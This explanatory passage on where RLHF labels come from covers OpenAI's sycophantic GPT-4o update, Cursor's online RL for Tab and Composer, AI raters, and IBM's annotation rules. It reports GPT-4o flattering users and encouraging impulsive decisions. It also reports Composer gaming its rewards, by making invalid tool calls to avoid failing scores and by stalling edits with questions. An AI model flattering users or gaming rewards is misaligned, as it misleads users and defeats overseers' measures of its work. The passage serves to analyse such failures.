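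In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT at the time, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

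An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen without any fault in the primary signal. Suppose the total reward is

$$R = (1-w)\,r_{\text{primary}} + w\,r_{\text{user}}$$

where $w$ is the weight on user feedback. A flattering reply scores 0.3 points lower than a candid one on the primary signal, but 0.9 points higher on the user signal. The candid reply earns more in total as long as $w$ is below 0.25. Above that, training favours flattery. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights.

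OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including ones to memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial but might have combined to cause the shift toward sycophancy. It said that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. In a shorter post from the same week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the shift to too much attention to short-term feedback. Neither post reports a version of the model trained without the thumbs data, so that data's contribution is unknown.

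The checks before release failed. OpenAI tried the new model on a small number of users and got good results on their thumbs ratings, their side-by-side preferences and how they used it. But if users' approval had taught the model to flatter, users would be expected to approve of it more, so the good results were hardly independent evidence of quality. The 2020 results had raised the same worry.

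OpenAI also had experienced designers who could have done what the 2020 researchers did. They knew its written rules for model behavior well and spent a lot of time with each new model. Some of them said that this one felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy to check their impressions against, and it went ahead because the users had liked the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

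OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, saw by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended, and began to restore the old version on Monday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so a great many may have used the flattering model before then. OpenAI then promised to let testers' doubts block a release even when user data looked good. It also considered an early testing phase for volunteers who wanted to give direct feedback, which would restore some of the conversation that thumbs ratings lack.

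Although users gave OpenAI live feedback all day, its training was not continuous. The company had released only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

### Retraining every few hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, retrains much faster. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how Cursor uses these choices directly as rewards. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If a programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

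$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore learns to stay silent when it has less than a 25% chance of being right. No reward model has to guess what programmers want, so none can become outdated. But the method needs fresh outputs for another reason. It relies on this formula for improving the average reward $J$:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{s,\;a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

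Here $s$ is the state of the code, $a$ is the model's suggestion, $R$ is the reward, and $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction in which to change the model's parameters. The average covers suggestions from the current model $\pi_\theta$. After an update, the old suggestions come from a different model and no longer give the right average. Cursor therefore releases a new version and collects data from it for the next update. The release and data collection together take 1.5 to 2 hours.

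The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If programmers wrote the same amount of code, they accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), and the rate rose because the model made fewer unwanted suggestions. For example, if they had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49.

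Cursor later applied the idea to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor releases a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updates the model and tests it for serious regressions before release. In a live comparison, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These gains are modest, and Cursor gives no margins of error.

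Composer also learned two ways to exploit the rewards. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model had made an invalid request to a tool, such as a file reader. The model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting those requests as failures. The model also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor changed the reward after its monitoring showed that the model was editing less and less.

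Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks more likely but also harder to hide, because real users are trying to get something done. This argument is more convincing for code than for conversation. A programmer usually finds out when an edit does not work, while someone who enjoys a flattering answer may never see a reason to complain. Even in code, users may keep an edit with a hidden security flaw, and the system would count it as a success. It was Cursor's staff who noticed the drop in editing, by watching the model's behavior directly.

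Cursor's schedule is close to the continuous collection that OpenAI abandoned after 2019, but Cursor runs tests between updates, a safeguard that OpenAI's runs lacked. The schedule also depends on steady, quick feedback from users. Composer's users currently respond within about an hour, but Cursor expects them to check in less often as the model takes on longer tasks. Cursor would then get fewer labels, each covering a finished piece of work.

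### AI raters and written rules

An AI rater removes the wait for human labels and can cost less. Suppose it uses 3,000 tokens to read and judge a comparison, at $2 per million tokens. Each label then costs 0.6 cents, so 200,000 labels cost $1,200, compared with $200,000 at the $1 per human label assumed earlier. Because a team can run many copies of the AI rater at once, it can label the current policy's outputs throughout training without keeping human raters on duty.

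For these reasons, teams new to RLHF often skip human data and use AI feedback or an existing reward model, Lambert writes. The public does not know how much of the preference data behind the leading models comes from people. For some tasks, a team needs no judge. To teach a model to follow instructions, the team can ask for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g", then ask again without that rule. The first poem becomes the preferred response to the full request, and the second becomes the rejected one.

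Other tasks need a judge. Researchers guide an AI judge with written principles or a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good answer. The judge receives these instructions with every comparison, so a revision takes effect immediately. The team can also have the judge relabel old data. At 0.6 cents per comparison, redoing 3,000 outdated ones would cost $18.

A rubric can't easily replace a confused rater who asks a question. If a rule is ambiguous, several people will probably read it differently, and the researchers will see them disagree. An AI rater may apply one reading to every comparison. Its labels then look consistent, but if that reading is wrong, the whole dataset shares the bias. Lambert notes that problems such as sycophancy often fall outside the criteria people think to give raters. A human rater may notice such a problem anyway and mention it. Researchers who use an AI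 rater have to look for it themselves, by labeling a sample and reading the cases where their labels differ from the model's.

IBM's project allows a small comparison between written rules and human judgment on the same work. The software commented automatically on conversations that broke certain rules. One rule was that a conversation with $Q$ questions should use at least $2(Q-1)$ different relevant passages, so five questions required eight. IBM's annotators then accepted or rejected the conversations. Among conversations from the outside company, 74% of the rejected ones had at least one automatic comment, but so did 60% of the accepted ones.

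Rosenthal and colleagues had 251 of these conversations reviewed. If the percentages apply to all 251, reviewers rejected about 36% of those with a comment and 23% of those without. The rules gave some indication of which conversations would be rejected, but they were a poor substitute for the reviewers. The real difference between the two rates may be larger or smaller, because reviewers saw the comments and could repair a conversation before accepting it.

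Conversations written by a language model showed a similar mismatch. They averaged 5.9 questions and only 4.6 different passages, less than half of what the rule requires at that length, yet reviewers accepted most of the ones they checked. These rules were simple counts. An AI rater with a good rubric could judge much subtler qualities, but people's standards would still be hard to write down in full.

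When AI models supply the labels, people still have to decide what the rubric should reward and check the AI rater's choices against human ones. According to Lambert, companies also pay people to write training prompts and to handle tasks at the limit of what models can do. The worker in the Longreads excerpt was paid to write rubrics and could discuss them with a reviewer. Close contact with researchers may matter more for writing rubrics than for ordinary labeling, since one badly written criterion can affect thousands of labels.

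The table compares these sources with raters whom researchers supervise directly, as in OpenAI's 2020 project.

| Source of labels | Freshness of outputs | Delay before labels affect the model | Who can ask questions | How the team notices errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| raters supervised by researchers | a mixture of older and newer models | until the team retrains after a batch | raters and researchers, directly | overlapping labels, researchers' own labels, conversation |
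| vendor's raters | the model available when the team prepares the batch | a week or more | often only the vendor's staff can ask the researchers | the vendor's checks, then samples from each delivery |
| users' thumbs ratings, as for GPT-4o | the model in service | until the next major update, often months | nobody | expert testers, complaints and changes in use after release |
| users' actions, as at Cursor | the current model or one a few hours old | about 2 to 5 hours | nobody | tests before each release, monitoring of the model's behavior |
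| AI raters | the current policy, if the team wants | seconds to minutes | researchers can query the AI rater, but it may not raise doubts itself | comparison with human labels on a sample |
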